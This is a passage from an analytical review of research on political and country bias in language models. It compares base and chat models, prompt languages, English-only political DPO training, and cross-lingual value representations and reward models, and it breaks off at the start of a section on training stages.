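| English scenario, Chinese question | −1.09 | +2.40 |
| Both Chinese | −0.07 | +1.86 |

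The table doesn't support their conclusion that the language of the scenario matters and the language of the question doesn't. Translating only the question moved Mistral by 1.93 log-odds, and it moved Qwen slightly more than translating only the scenario did. A study that translates the questions but leaves other material in English would probably measure only part of the language gap in these models.

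### What the models wrote when they could explain

The written answers are the check closest to ordinary use. They broadly agree with the forced choice, but only when measured by the probabilities of the two letters just before the model chose. The letters the models actually chose, in 60 replies from each chat model, look different.

Qwen chose China and its opponents almost equally often. In a dispute between China and Indonesia, it chose option B whichever country was listed there, and each time wrote that this country's actions seemed more justified. Its preference for China was visible only in the probabilities. Llama, Yi and GLM also chose China about half the time, and Baichuan slightly less often. Only Mistral and Gemma leaned strongly against China, choosing it in about 25% and 29% of their replies.

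The study's clearest example of a biased chat model therefore showed no bias in the answers a user would read, at least in this format. Bladon and Bent always took the most probable next token. If they had sampled replies instead, the preference in Qwen's probabilities might have appeared as a modest lead for China.

GLM changed in a different way. It was nearly neutral in the forced choice, but its score fell to −2.47 after it wrote out its reasoning. When Bladon and Bent replaced the reasoning with a fixed neutral text, the score was −0.32, so the reasoning produced most of the change. They suggest that post-training altered GLM's immediate answer but left a deeper preference intact. That would weaken the one apparent case of flattening, because GLM's small language gap was measured in the forced choice.

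### What the base models may already have learned

The most important objection is still that the base models may have preferences that the forced choice doesn't reveal. A useful control would be to ask them questions with a known answer, such as which of two countries has more people, in the same format. If they were evenly split on those too, like the base models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested on factual survey questions, their even split on the disputes would be weak evidence that they are neutral.

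Other methods do find political leanings that come from pretraining. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) measured the probability models assign to text from different political parties and compared this with how well they translate it. The lower the probability a base model assigned to a party's text, the worse the instruction-tuned version translated it. The paper concludes that instruction tuning hardly affects this kind of unfairness.

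There is also direct evidence that pretraining data can change what a model writes about China. In one experiment in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, researchers continued pretraining the base model Llama 2 13B on Chinese state-coordinated media. After only 6,400 documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time when prompted in Chinese. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with writing systems similar to Chinese. The study also found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset, matched state-coordinated media.

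This shows that the paper's title, *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, is too strong. Pretraining data can shift a model's attitude to the Chinese government, even if the base models that Bladon and Bent tested showed little preference in disputes between countries. The two studies also measured different things, and a model could praise China's institutions and still judge an airspace incident impartially.

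Pretraining and post-training are not fully separate in Qwen models. Alibaba used an earlier Qwen chat model to filter the pretraining data for Qwen 2.5 and to write some of it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *Qwen2 Technical Report* that the pretraining data for Qwen2, like that for earlier Qwen models, included instruction data. A Qwen base model may therefore have absorbed some of the style and caution of a chat model. Yang and colleagues also describe a dataset covering about 30 languages, including English, whereas Bladon and Bent stress that Qwen's base model was neutral despite learning mainly from Chinese text.

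GLM's base model is the least certain to be a true base model. Its score for China was −1.47, far from those of the other base models, and its scores varied much more across countries than theirs did. Post-training reduced this spread in GLM but increased it in every other family. Bladon and Bent suspect that the released base model had already been trained on instruction data. If so, the reduced spread is a difference between two stages of post-training, and is weak evidence of how post-training changes a true base model.

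### Translations and missing topics

Claude's translations of the scenarios follow the style of the state news agency Xinhua in Chinese and of Agence France-Presse in French. A Chinese prompt therefore differs from the English one in journalistic style as well as language. Base and chat models received the same translations, so a bad translation alone can't explain why the gap differs between them. But chat models may respond more strongly to the style of a prompt, which could explain some of the growth in the gaps. Translations by several people in a plainer style would help to separate the effects of style and language.

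Every scenario has to make sense with any two countries in either role, so the test leaves out Taiwan, Xinjiang, Hong Kong and the origins of COVID-19. Bladon and Bent expect Chinese developers' preferences to be strongest on these topics. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) had chat models write about political issues in English and Chinese, and found that the prompt language mattered most on China-related issues, especially sovereignty and human rights. The language gaps on such topics could be larger than those in the 31 scenarios, but measuring how much of them post-training created would require testing base models too.

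## An audit of bias towards people, countries and companies in three languages

Bladon and Bent made models take sides in disputes that have no right answer. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) instead used a task with right answers to test whether a name could lead models to answer incorrectly. Contrary to Bladon and Bent's results, base models already favoured some countries over others, and chat models varied less between languages than base models did.

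Sixteen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters classified sentences in English, Russian and Chinese about 984 politicians, 228 countries and territories, and 1,200 companies. The models did four tasks for each group, such as judging whether a country's action was credible or how badly a company had broken the rules. The audit used about 1,000 sentences per task and four versions of the prompt, which produced 1.9 billion data points.

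### One sentence, many names

In one template, a country, X, circulated an ambitious policy roadmap, but its funding claims collapsed when its partners asked for proof. The right label is "Not Credible", whether X is Sweden or Algeria. If the model rates Sweden as more credible than Algeria, the difference can only come from the name, so Elbouanani and colleagues count it as bias. GPT-5.1 wrote each sentence to fit a chosen label without mentioning real places or events. DeepL translated the sentences, and native speakers checked them.

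For a template $t$ and a name $e$, the model gives each label $k$ a probability. Each label also has a weight $w_k$, which is higher for more favourable labels: 2 for "Credible" and 1 for "Not Credible". The normalized score is:

$$s(e,t)=\sum_k w_k\,P(k\mid t,e), \qquad \delta(e,t)=\frac{s(e,t)-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of $s$ over all the names in that template. Suppose countries get an average probability of 10% for "Credible" on the roadmap sentence, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A country at 14% scores +1 and one at 8% scores −0.5, although the model would label both "Not Credible". A name's bias score is the average of its $\delta$ over templates and tasks.

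Because the score is divided by $\sigma_t$, it measures how consistently a model favours a name but shows little about how much the name changes the answer. If changing the name moves one model's probabilities by up to 20 points and another's by up to 0.2, in the same proportions, the two models get identical scores. After the division, the standard deviation across names is 1 on every template, so a name has a large average only if it scores consistently high or consistently low across templates.

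Accuracy gives a better idea of the practical effect. Elbouanani and colleagues report it as F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and wrongly assigned labels. F1 stayed close to the average for most names but fell well below it for a few. It was 0.10 below average when the sentence mentioned North Korea, and 0.16 below on the credibility task. Replacing every name with "X" made no significant difference.

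Some texts determine their label less clearly than the roadmap sentence does. Average F1 for countries was 0.868 on credibility, which has two labels, but 0.451 on humanitarian urgency, which has four. On company violations, which have six labels from "No Violation" to "Fraud", average F1 was 0.375. Whether a breach is "Major" or "Severe" is partly a matter of opinion, so some of what the audit counts as error may be reasonable disagreement. Such disagreement still wouldn't justify giving two countries different labels for the same act.

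The artificial sentences seem to be a fair substitute for real ones. Elbouanani and colleagues repeated the measurement with news articles, social media posts and fact-checked statements, after masking the names and removing revealing details. For the seven models they list, the correlations between the two sets of bias scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.98, and most were above 0.8.

### Which names the models favoured

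Western industrialized countries averaged 0.277, compared with −0.053 for the Global South, the mostly poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Sweden scored highest, at 0.62, and North Korea lowest, at −1.26. Politicians from the left to the centre averaged 0.040, while those on the right and far right averaged −0.052. Jacinda Ardern had the highest score of any politician (0.55) and Donald Trump the lowest (−0.87). Western companies also scored higher than those from the Global South, but by a smaller margin.

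The overall average is pro-Western, but some scores reverse between tasks, so it is a poor guide to any particular task. On breaches of international law, the models judged the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia harshly, and Ukraine and Taiwan favourably. Israel averaged 0.149 on the other three tasks and −0.427 on this one. European companies scored well on product quality, but the models also suspected them of more violations.

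The models' responses to little-known politicians seem to have depended mainly on first names. Two Polish politicians called Piotr and two politicians with Spanish names, both called Rafael, were among the pairs they treated most alike. An earlier study by Elbouanani and Popescu with Evan Dufraisse, *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025), found that models rated names of Russian or Hungarian origin less favourably than Western ones after controlling for politics.

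### English, Russian and Chinese prompts

The direction of bias was the same in all three prompt languages. Right-wing politicians, non-Western countries, and companies in defence, pharmaceuticals and real estate did worse. The average absolute score was more than twice as large in English.

| Prompt language | Average size of bias | F1, politicians | F1, countries | F1, companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
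| English | 0.203 | 0.726 | 0.745 | 0.639 |
| Russian | 0.088 | 0.683 | 0.718 | 0.601 |
| Chinese | 0.085 | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.540 |

Elbouanani and colleagues attribute the larger deviations in English to training that relies mainly on English. Part of the difference may come from the way bias is measured. A model that often misreads Chinese sentences will rank the names less consistently across templates, so its scores will shrink towards zero even if its preferences are just as strong. The audit also found that adding worked examples to the prompt, or using numbers instead of words as labels, raised accuracy and slightly increased the bias scores, which fits this explanation.

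Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the models were nearly as accurate in Russian as in English but had much smaller bias scores in Russian. Unfamiliar spellings may contribute. A Polish mayor's name in Cyrillic or Chinese characters probably calls up fewer associations than the original, though this is less likely for country names.

Asking in the local language gave local names no clear advantage. Russian names scored 0.001 in English and −0.031 in Russian. The paper states that Chinese names scored lower in Chinese than in English, but the figures that follow, read in the same order, are 0.021 for Chinese and −0.054 for English, which would make the Chinese score higher. The mismatch remains in the newest version of the paper. The two numbers are probably in the wrong order, since an appendix describes China as scoring lower in Chinese. However, the appendix covers only the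 country, and the figures appear to include Chinese politicians and companies.

The uncertainty matters little because both differences are small. Cohen's d, the difference divided by the standard deviation, is 0.285 for Chinese names and 0.167 for Russian names. Elbouanani and colleagues treat anything below 0.2 as negligible.

### Base and chat models

Only one comparison in the audit is directly about flattening. Bias varied less across languages in the chat models (0.346) than in the base models (0.432), a reduction of about a fifth. But the next part of the paper gives the same two numbers for the overall size of bias in chat and base models. The effect sizes differ, though, with d = 0.434 for variation across languages and d = 0.086 for overall bias. Two different quantities are very unlikely to agree to three decimal places in both groups, so one of the pairs is almost certainly a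 copying error. The repeated numbers are still in the newest version.

The averages of 0.346 for the audit's twelve chat models and 0.432 for its four base models probably measure variation across languages. They look far too high to measure overall bias, which averaged only 0.203 in English. They also fit the paper's other figures for variation across languages, which are 0.246 for Aya, a chat model from the Canadian company Cohere, and 0.375 for the other models. If the two averages measure this variation, the fifteen models other than Aya average about 0.376, almost exactly the published figure.

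This leaves no reliable number for the abstract's claim that instruction tuning reduces bias. The paper's charts give the claim some support. The base versions of Llama 3 70B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B deviate further from zero than their chat versions, while both versions of Llama 3 8B stay close to zero. However, the passage that reports the reduction also describes bias in the base models as "attenuated", which contradicts the claim. If the published effect size of 0.086 is right, the reduction is negligible by the paper's own standard.

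The lack of a reliable figure for overall bias also makes the flattening harder to interpret. Without one, we can't rule out that post-training weakened the preference in general without making the languages any more alike in relative terms. Suppose a base model gives a country a score of 0.40 in English and 0.20 in Chinese, and post-training lowers both by a fifth, to 0.32 and 0.16. The gap between the languages falls from 0.20 to 0.16, but the English score is still twice the Chinese one.

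The two groups of models are also poorly matched. All four base models are versions of Llama 3 or Qwen3, while the chat group also includes Qwen2.5, Mistral and Aya. Leaving out Aya would raise the chat average from 0.346 to about 0.355. Newer Qwen models had slightly larger bias scores than older ones of the same size, and the newer ones make up half of the base group but only a quarter of the chat group. Elbouanani and colleagues tested the groups as independent samples, although all four base models have a chat version in the audit. Their data are public, so anyone could compare the four matched pairs.

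There is firmer evidence that the base models already preferred Western countries and left-leaning politicians. Elbouanani and colleagues conclude that post-training restrains associations from earlier training and adds no new kinds of bias. The restraining effect is plausible, but the evidence doesn't establish that post-training adds no new kinds of bias, because averages over broad groups of countries could easily miss a new preference for one country, such as the preference for China that post-training gave Qwen 2.5.

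### Why the disputes gave a different answer

In the study of disputes, by contrast, most base models were nearly neutral, and language gaps usually grew after post-training. Excluding GLM, the spread of preferences across countries was 2.4 to 8.9 percentage points in the base models and up to 33.6 in the chat models.

The choice of models explains some of this. Bladon and Bent tested no models with more than 9 billion parameters, and in the audit larger models had higher bias scores than smaller ones (0.105 against 0.076). The study of disputes also did not include three of the audit's four base models, among them the most strongly biased ones.

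Llama 3 8B is the only model whose base and chat versions were both tested in both studies. In the disputes, post-training moved it away from China. In the audit, the scores of both versions cluster around zero. Since the models are the same, the difference must come from the task or the scoring. The comparison is rough, because the audit gives no separate score for China for this pair, and in the disputes the chat model put only 55% of its probability on the two answer letters in English. The audit also included the chat version of Qwen 2.5 7B, which leaned furthest towards China in the disputes, but not its base model.

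The contrast between clear text and an open dispute is a more promising explanation. *Task Matters* (2025) examined what happens when the text in a prompt conflicts with what a model learned in training. The conflict had little effect on tasks that needed little knowledge, but substantially reduced performance on tasks that depended on knowledge. An audit sentence contains nearly everything the model needs to choose a label. When each side of a dispute has a plausible story, the text gives the model less to go on, so its attitude to the countries can influence the answer more.

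Openness alone doesn't make chat models more biased than base models. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) used BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. Models were much less biased when the text gave enough information to answer the question. When it didn't, base models relied on stereotypes more than chat models did. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), which adapts the test to Spanish and Catalan, also found clearer bias in base models.

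The right answer to an unsettled BBQ question is that nobody can tell, and post-training may teach models to choose it. The disputes involving Bladon and Bent did not offer that option. The format can matter a great deal. In other experiments in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, modelled on surveys of people, the biases of chat models were reversed rather than reduced. Researchers could separate the effect of the task from that of the models by removing the part of each audit sentence that settles the label, then giving both versions to the four matched pairs in all three languages.

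A clear task might also explain why the languages came closer together. The correct label is the same in English and Chinese, so training that helps a model find it should make its answers in the two languages more similar, regardless of any change in its values. In a dispute, there is no correct answer for the two languages to converge on. The audit can't confirm this explanation, because its normalized scores rescale any remaining differences to the same spread.

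Elbouanani and colleagues prefer to explain the results by English-centred training data, which would account for the shared direction of bias and the lack of a home advantage in Russian and Chinese. Their best evidence is Aya, a model they describe as trained on translated English data. Its bias was about as strong as is usual in English and varied less across languages than other models' bias did. But this is a single model, and the difference in variation has an effect size of only 0.147.

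The explanation also fits almost any result, because the languages would become more alike if the effects of English training carried over to Chinese, and less alike if those effects stayed in English. The gap seems to have grown for the Western models in the disputes. Training on English also doesn't prevent a model from answering differently in Chinese. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, all eleven chat models moved towards China's side when open questions about tensions between the United States and China were asked in Mandarin, wherever the models' developers were based.

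The last explanation is task discipline, the idea that post-training teaches a model to do the task in the prompt and ignore what it associates with a name. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) tested something similar by putting false statements into prompts. In three model families, chat models were less likely than base models to accept a brief false statement and more likely to answer from memory. When a coherent passage supported the falsehood, both kinds of model followed it 88% to 100% of the time. Chat models evidently don't follow the text more closely than base models in general. An audit sentence gives evidence for its label, which makes it more like the coherent passage, so base and chat models should differ little on it. This would fit a negligible effect of post-training on overall bias.

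Base models may also have trouble with the answer format. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) could not calculate the bias of Llama and OLMo base models from prompts without examples, because the models didn't answer "yes" or "no". Half of the audit's prompts had no examples, and the audit doesn't report how much probability the base models gave to the permitted labels. Comparing base and chat models only on prompts with examples would be fairer. When the political bias study did this with its yes-or-no questions, post-training had a small or moderate effect on most of them. But on a question about stay-at-home parenting, both Llama 3.1 8B and 70B went from favouring "yes" to favouring "no".

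## Political training in English tested in five languages

Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers who compare released base and chat models have to guess which data changed the answers. For *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) trained two chat models themselves, towards the political left or right, using only English text. They then tested the models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian.

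Weeber and colleagues call a model "unaligned" before this political training, but every such model was already a chat model that its developer had post-trained. They left out base models because these didn't follow the answer format. Their results therefore show what a further round of post-training does to a chat model, and give no direct evidence about the step from base model to chat model.

### Why matching opinions don't prove transfer

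Suppose a chat model supports a carbon tax equally strongly in English and Italian. It may have one opinion that it expresses in both languages, or two separate opinions that agree. The two might agree because the English and Italian training texts took similar positions, or because the developer trained the model to give the same answers in both languages. Changing the opinion in one language and checking whether it also changes in the other can show which explanation is right, while asking more questions can't.

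| If opinions are | Before political training | After political training in English |
|---|---|---|
| Shared between languages | Similar in all five languages | All five languages move |
| Separate for each language | Similar or different | Only English moves |

Political training in English could shift a model's answers in Italian only half as far as its answers in English, so the size of the shift in each language matters as well as its direction.

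### Fifteen chat models and 239 statements

The statements come from European voting advice applications, websites that ask voters which policies they agree with and then suggest a party. Weeber and colleagues used 239 statements on eight issues, including environmental protection, the welfare state, migration, and law and order. Every statement exists in all five languages, either as an original or as a translation.

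Each model answered 72 versions of each statement, which combined different instructions, paraphrases, negations and answer orders. Sampling 30 answers per version gave 516,240 answers per model in each language. The opinion score is the number of answers in favour of a policy minus the number against it, divided by the total. For example, 24 answers in favour and 6 against give a score of 0.6.

Only six of the fifteen models passed at least half of six robustness tests on average: Phi-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B, Aya 23 8B, Mixtral 8x7B, Command R 35B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. One test checked whether a model changed sides when the statement was negated. Filtering out the other models was sensible, but it removed all five from Occiglot, a project that builds models for European languages. Four of those were bilingual models for German, Spanish, French or Italian, which might have been more likely to express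 different opinions in different languages.

The six remaining models mostly leaned left in every language. Averaged over all issues, none of the other four languages differed significantly from English. The main exception was environmental protection, which the models supported significantly more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. When Weeber and colleagues tested each model separately, only Command R, Aya 23 and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed significant differences between languages, and only on environmental protection and the welfare state. The models' uniformity doesn't match the surveys, in which European countries differ considerably on a left-to-right scale.

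Finding few significant differences is only limited evidence that the five languages gave the same results. The test used for individual models, Kruskal-Wallis, treats the languages as unrelated samples, although all five contain the same statements. If every environmental statement scored 0.1 higher in German than in English, the test could easily miss it, because scores vary much more than that from one statement to another. Some issues also had few statements, and migration had only 16. A test that compared each statement with its own translation would detect smaller differences.

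Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, used the same kind of test and found significant differences between languages in all seven of their chat models. They gave the models the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic and a social axis, in 14 languages and with eleven wordings of the instruction. Each run produces a single position, so the significance test is much more sensitive because it compares the differences between languages with the small variation between wordings rather than the large variation between statements. In the largest Aya model, 53 of the 91 pairs of languages differed significantly on the social axis.

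Weeber and colleagues did not test Turkish, Persian, Polish or Slovenian, the languages that Gurgurov and colleagues single out for diverging from the usual left-libertarian pattern. Some of that divergence may come from missing answers, since Persian also had many unusable replies. *Navigating the Political Compass* (2025) tested 15 models in the official languages of the 50 most populous countries and also found that the prompt language strongly influences a model's apparent ideology. So the first experiment supports a claim about five Western European languages, but probably not a wider one.

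### Training towards the left and towards the right

For the second experiment, Weeber and colleagues used DPO to train two of the most reliable models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, on sentences from party manifestos written in English. The manifestos came from the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland, South Africa, Australia and New Zealand. Political scientists had already labelled the sentences by topic, and two annotators decided which labels supported or opposed each of the eight issues.

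Each training dataset used 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements. Every statement appeared twice, with the answer options in a different order each time, which gave 20,000 examples. If a manifesto sentence called for more regulation of markets, the left-wing dataset marked "agree" as the better answer and "disagree" as the worse one, and the right-wing dataset did the opposite. Agreement was the better answer in half of the examples, so a model had to respond to what the statement meant rather than agree with everything.

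Training in English moved the models' answers in the intended direction on most issues in all five languages. Right-wing training moved them much further than left-wing training, since both models had started on the left. Phi-3.5 showed no significant differences between languages afterwards. Llama 3.1 showed one, on the welfare state after right-wing training, and a smaller, non-significant one on restrictive financial policy. If the models held separate opinions in each language, training in English should not have changed their answers in German, French, Spanish and Italian.

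A second set of training data, with sentences sorted by a standard left-right index of manifesto topics, produced the same result, but weaker. Weeber and colleagues suspect that many of those topics had little to do with the test statements.

It is harder to say how equal the shifts were. The paper shows them in charts without giving the numbers, so "almost uniformly" is based on how the charts look and on the same insensitive test as before. An Italian shift 90% as large as the English one would probably be judged equal. The opinion score also has a ceiling, and close to it, quite different shifts in log-odds look almost the same.

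The languages were already close together before the training, so there was hardly any gap to preserve or shrink. The experiment is good evidence that English training did not create large new differences between these languages. But it can't distinguish a uniform shift from flattening, because either one would leave the languages close together.

Weeber and colleagues report figures that show a clear drop in the share of usable answers outside English after training, although they describe the effect as minimal.

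| Language | Usable answers before training | Usable answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| English | 99.4% | 96.3% |
| German | 95.5% | 89.7% |
| Italian | 97.8% | 90.7% |
| Spanish | 97.8% | 87.0% |
| French | 98.1% | 86.5% |

The first column covers all six robust models, but the second covers only the trained versions of Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1, so part of the drop may come from the change of models. Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on English data may be more likely to answer a French question in English, which their software would not recognize as a valid reply. The missing answers are too few to explain why opinions moved in every language, but they could hide modest differences between languages in how far they moved.

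### What the trained models wrote

The training examples and the test used the same format, so the models might have learned how to answer questionnaires without changing much else. To check, Weeber and colleagues had the models write short opinionated texts on four issues. Each issue had three pairs of opposing ideas, such as privatization and public ownership, and the models wrote 30 texts for each prompt. Llama 3.1 70B then rated how strongly each text supported the idea.

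In free writing, the left-trained models produced the most left-wing texts and the right-trained models the least left-wing, with the original models in between. But almost all the models still leaned left, including those trained towards the right.

This check provides less evidence about transfer between languages, because the writing instruction that Weeber and colleagues publish is in English and their main result is an average for each model. The evidence that English training changed opinions in the other four languages comes from the agree-or-disagree questions.

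### A shared direction for each value

Weeber and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why training on English manifestos would change an answer in Italian, but they test neither. English may act as the model's "first language" and dominate the others, or transfer between all languages may be so strong that training in any of them would have the same effect.

Work on models' internal activity makes some form of sharing plausible. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, looked for seven concepts, including fairness, truthfulness and everyday morality, in 16 languages. For each concept they collected pairs of contrasting texts. One pair on everyday morality has a narrator who either exposes the truth about an employee spreading fake news or covers it up. They recorded the model's internal activity at the last token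 of each text, as a long list of numbers, and averaged the differences:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r_i^{+}-r_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $r_i^{+}$ is the activity for the positive text in pair $i$, $r_i^{-}$ is the activity for the negative text, and $N$ is the number of pairs. What the two texts share, such as the employee and the fake news, tends to cancel out, leaving a direction, $v$, that points from the negative side of the concept to the positive side. Xu and colleagues calculated a separate direction for each concept, language and layer of the model.

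To check that a direction tracks its concept, the researchers tested it on new pairs of positive and negative texts. A direction ranks a pair correctly if the positive text lies further along it than the negative text, so guessing would be right half the time. Averaged over the concepts, accuracy was at least 65% even for the smallest models, in every language known to be in their pretraining data. The largest BLOOMZ model, from a family trained on an unusually even mix of languages, had accuracy above 81% in ten of its twelve languages.

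In the three 7-billion-parameter models, the English and French directions for the same concept had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.95, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 for different concepts. The similarity between different concepts may arise because all the directions partly reflect a general contrast between good and bad. The much higher similarity for the same concept shows that the models represent a concept such as fairness in much the same way in both languages.

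A simplified calculation shows how this could spread the effect of English training to other languages. Suppose the training moves the model's activity one unit along the English direction for a concept. The activity would then move 0.95 units along the French direction if the two directions have a similarity of 0.95, but only 0.4 units if their similarity is 0.4. Real training changes a model in more complicated ways, and Xu and colleagues didn't study political opinions, but the calculation fits the near-equal shifts in five closely connected languages.

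A model could use one direction for fairness in German and Turkish and still express different opinions in the two languages, because it could place the same policy at different points along that direction. Pushing the model's activity along the direction would then produce a uniform shift, moving both answers and leaving the gap between them. Xu and colleagues translated all their texts from English with Google Translate, so they measured how models represent English examples of each value in other languages. They deliberately left cultural differences in what counts as fair for later work.

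### Transfer from languages with more data

The similarities were uneven and depended on the pretraining data. English makes up 89.7% of Llama 2's pretraining text and French only 0.16%. In the chat version, the English directions differed somewhat from those of the other languages, which resembled one another more closely. In BLOOMZ, the directions for its four rarest languages, Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa, were the least similar to the rest. However, the directions for Tamil and Telugu, which are related languages, closely resembled each other, as did those for Swahili and Chichewa.

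Xu and colleagues also tested transfer by using one language's direction to sort texts in another. They counted a transfer as successful if that direction was at least as accurate as the second language's own. In the Llama 2 and Qwen chat models, most of the successful transfers were from the dominant languages to the others. In Llama 2, no other language's direction was as accurate as the English one on English texts.

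Part of the reason is how they define success. A language with plenty of training text has an accurate direction of its own that a borrowed one can't easily match, while a language with little text can easily gain from borrowing. On the concept of duty, Llama 2 7B was 97.5% accurate in English and 81.4% in Hungarian, so an English direction had far more room to succeed in Hungarian than a Hungarian direction had in English.

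Accuracy doesn't fully explain which directions transfer, though. In Llama 2 7B, many directions still failed in other languages even when they came from a language with more accurate ones. Transfer was much more balanced in the largest BLOOMZ model. In one comparison, the directions from all seven other languages worked on English texts at least as well as the English direction. English was also a poor source for other languages in that model, even though its directions were the most accurate. This suggests that English dominates as a source when it dominates the pretraining data, and not because of anything about the language itself.

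Newer work also supports this, including the transfer of Chinese value directions in *Same Values, Different Languages?*. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared directions for positive and negative sentiment in Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2. Each language's direction had a similarity of at least 0.93 to one computed from several languages together, with Javanese lowest in Qwen, at 0.937. These figures probably overstate how much of a value is shared across languages, because a combined direction naturally resembles those of the languages used to compute it, and sentiment is simpler than morality.

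Models may also represent some local cultural knowledge separately. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) compared two directions in a model's internal representations, one that brings other languages closer to English and one that draws out local cultural knowledge. The two were nearly perpendicular in the deeper layers, so shifting a representation along one would barely move it along the other, but they overlapped more in shallower layers. If local customs are represented partly separately, English training could shift general political opinions in every language without changing answers about those customs.

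### English reward models for other languages

English preferences can also reach other languages through the reward model. A developer who wants to post-train a model in Spanish but has ratings only for English answers can use a reward model trained on those ratings to score the Spanish answers. The Spanish training then follows the judgments of English-speaking raters.

A reward model trained in one language can improve the general quality of a model's writing in another. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models in six languages and used each to improve summaries in the other five. When they picked the highest-scoring of several summaries, a larger language model preferred it to the ordinary SFT model's summary 58.8% of the time on average, where 50% would mean no improvement. With human judges, the figure was above 70% in some tests of summaries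 and dialogue. English was often the best language for training the reward model. Sometimes a reward model from another language beat one trained in the target language, possibly because reward models score certain words too highly, and a model writing in a different language can't exploit this.

*Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models trained on 86,000 English examples with ones trained on machine translations of those examples. The English-trained models were on average 2.6 to 6.0 percentage points better in Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. Hong and colleagues found that English training changed the underlying model's representations of the five languages least, and they think this is why it generalized best. Translation errors in the other training sets may also have contributed to the difference.

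Much of the English reward models' advantage came from reasoning tasks such as mathematics and programming, which have little to do with values. In Chinese, they gained 17 and 27 points on reasoning but lost 11 and 14 on ordinary chat. Without the reasoning tasks, they did slightly worse in Chinese than the Chinese reward models. On safety questions, the part of the test closest to values, the English reward models led in all four languages by 0.2 to 4.5 points.

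A study of DPO found much weaker transfer. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a Llama 3 8B model trained on English preferences to choose the better of two answers, scoring each by how much the training had raised its probability. They compared these choices with GPT-4o's, a test on which random choices would score 0.5.

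| Language of the prompt | English answers | Spanish answers | Russian answers | German answers | French answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the answer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

With German prompts and answers, the preferences learned in English performed little better than chance. Prompting in English with an instruction to reply in German recovered most of the loss. Yang and colleagues used only 100 pairs per language, so the small differences between languages mean little, but the other four languages all fell well below English. This is the opposite of what the manifesto experiment suggests, although both experiments used DPO on a Llama 3 model of the same size.

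Whether training carries over to other languages probably depends on the kind of preference it teaches. The manifesto training taught one consistent pattern, with answers that were simply "agree" or "disagree". General preference data rewards many qualities at once, including accuracy, tone and detail, and the differences between two answers are often subtle. A strong, simple signal may transfer more easily than a weak, mixed one.

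Reward models also work less reliably in languages with less data. *Relic* (2025) found that reward models trained on high-resource languages often perform poorly in low-resource Indian languages. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found better and more consistent results in languages such as English and Chinese than in Thai or Vietnamese. General skill is improving, and *CroCo* (2026) reports that two newer models beat earlier ones on a test in 23 languages besides English. But a reward model can identify a clear, correct Thai answer and still misjudge what Thai readers consider polite. *CRISP* (2026) cites growing evidence that strong general performance doesn't guarantee good judgment of culture-dependent preferences.

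### Distant languages, larger models and ordinary training

All five languages in the political experiment are European, have plenty of training text and share an alphabet. Weeber and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese or Arabic might behave differently. They expect languages with less pretraining data to follow English even more closely, because the model has less text from which to learn different opinions. That is reasonable for the opinions a model starts with, but less so for the effect of new training, since in *GRPO Beyond English*, reasoning skills learned in other languages transferred less well to Swahili and Telugu than to languages with more data.

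Weeber and colleagues cite some contrary evidence from Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, who used English data to make models less biased and less toxic. DPO also reduced bias in other languages, with no systematic difference between Western and non-Western ones. Reducing bias is again a fairly simple goal, so distance between languages may matter less when the training pushes clearly in one direction.

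Both politically trained models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models might share more between languages. Xu and colleagues found that the share of successful transfers of value directions rose from 48% to 71% as BLOOMZ models grew. In Llama 2, it rose from 30% to 47% between the two smaller sizes and then stopped rising. The directions did not become steadily more similar as the models grew.

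The greatest difference from everyday post-training is the data, since developers don't normally train a model on 20,000 examples that all take the same political side. When Bladon and Bent compared base models with ordinary chat models, attitudes to China moved about half as far in Chinese as in English. This could be because Chinese is more distant from English, because ordinary training data carries a weaker political signal, or both. Repeating the manifesto experiment in Chinese and Turkish would help to separate these explanations, especially if some copies of the model were trained on the political examples mixed with ordinary assistant data. Training another copy on Turkish manifestos would show whether the opinions a model expresses in English can move as easily as those in the other languages did.

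## Which stage of training sets a model's values

Unlike the manifestos, developers' ordinary training data isn't chosen for its politics, and models learn from it in stages. To find out when ordinary training changes a model's values, Bhatia and colleagues trained base models with SFT and then preference optimization, saved copies along the way, and asked every copy the same questions.

### Stances during supervised fine-tuning

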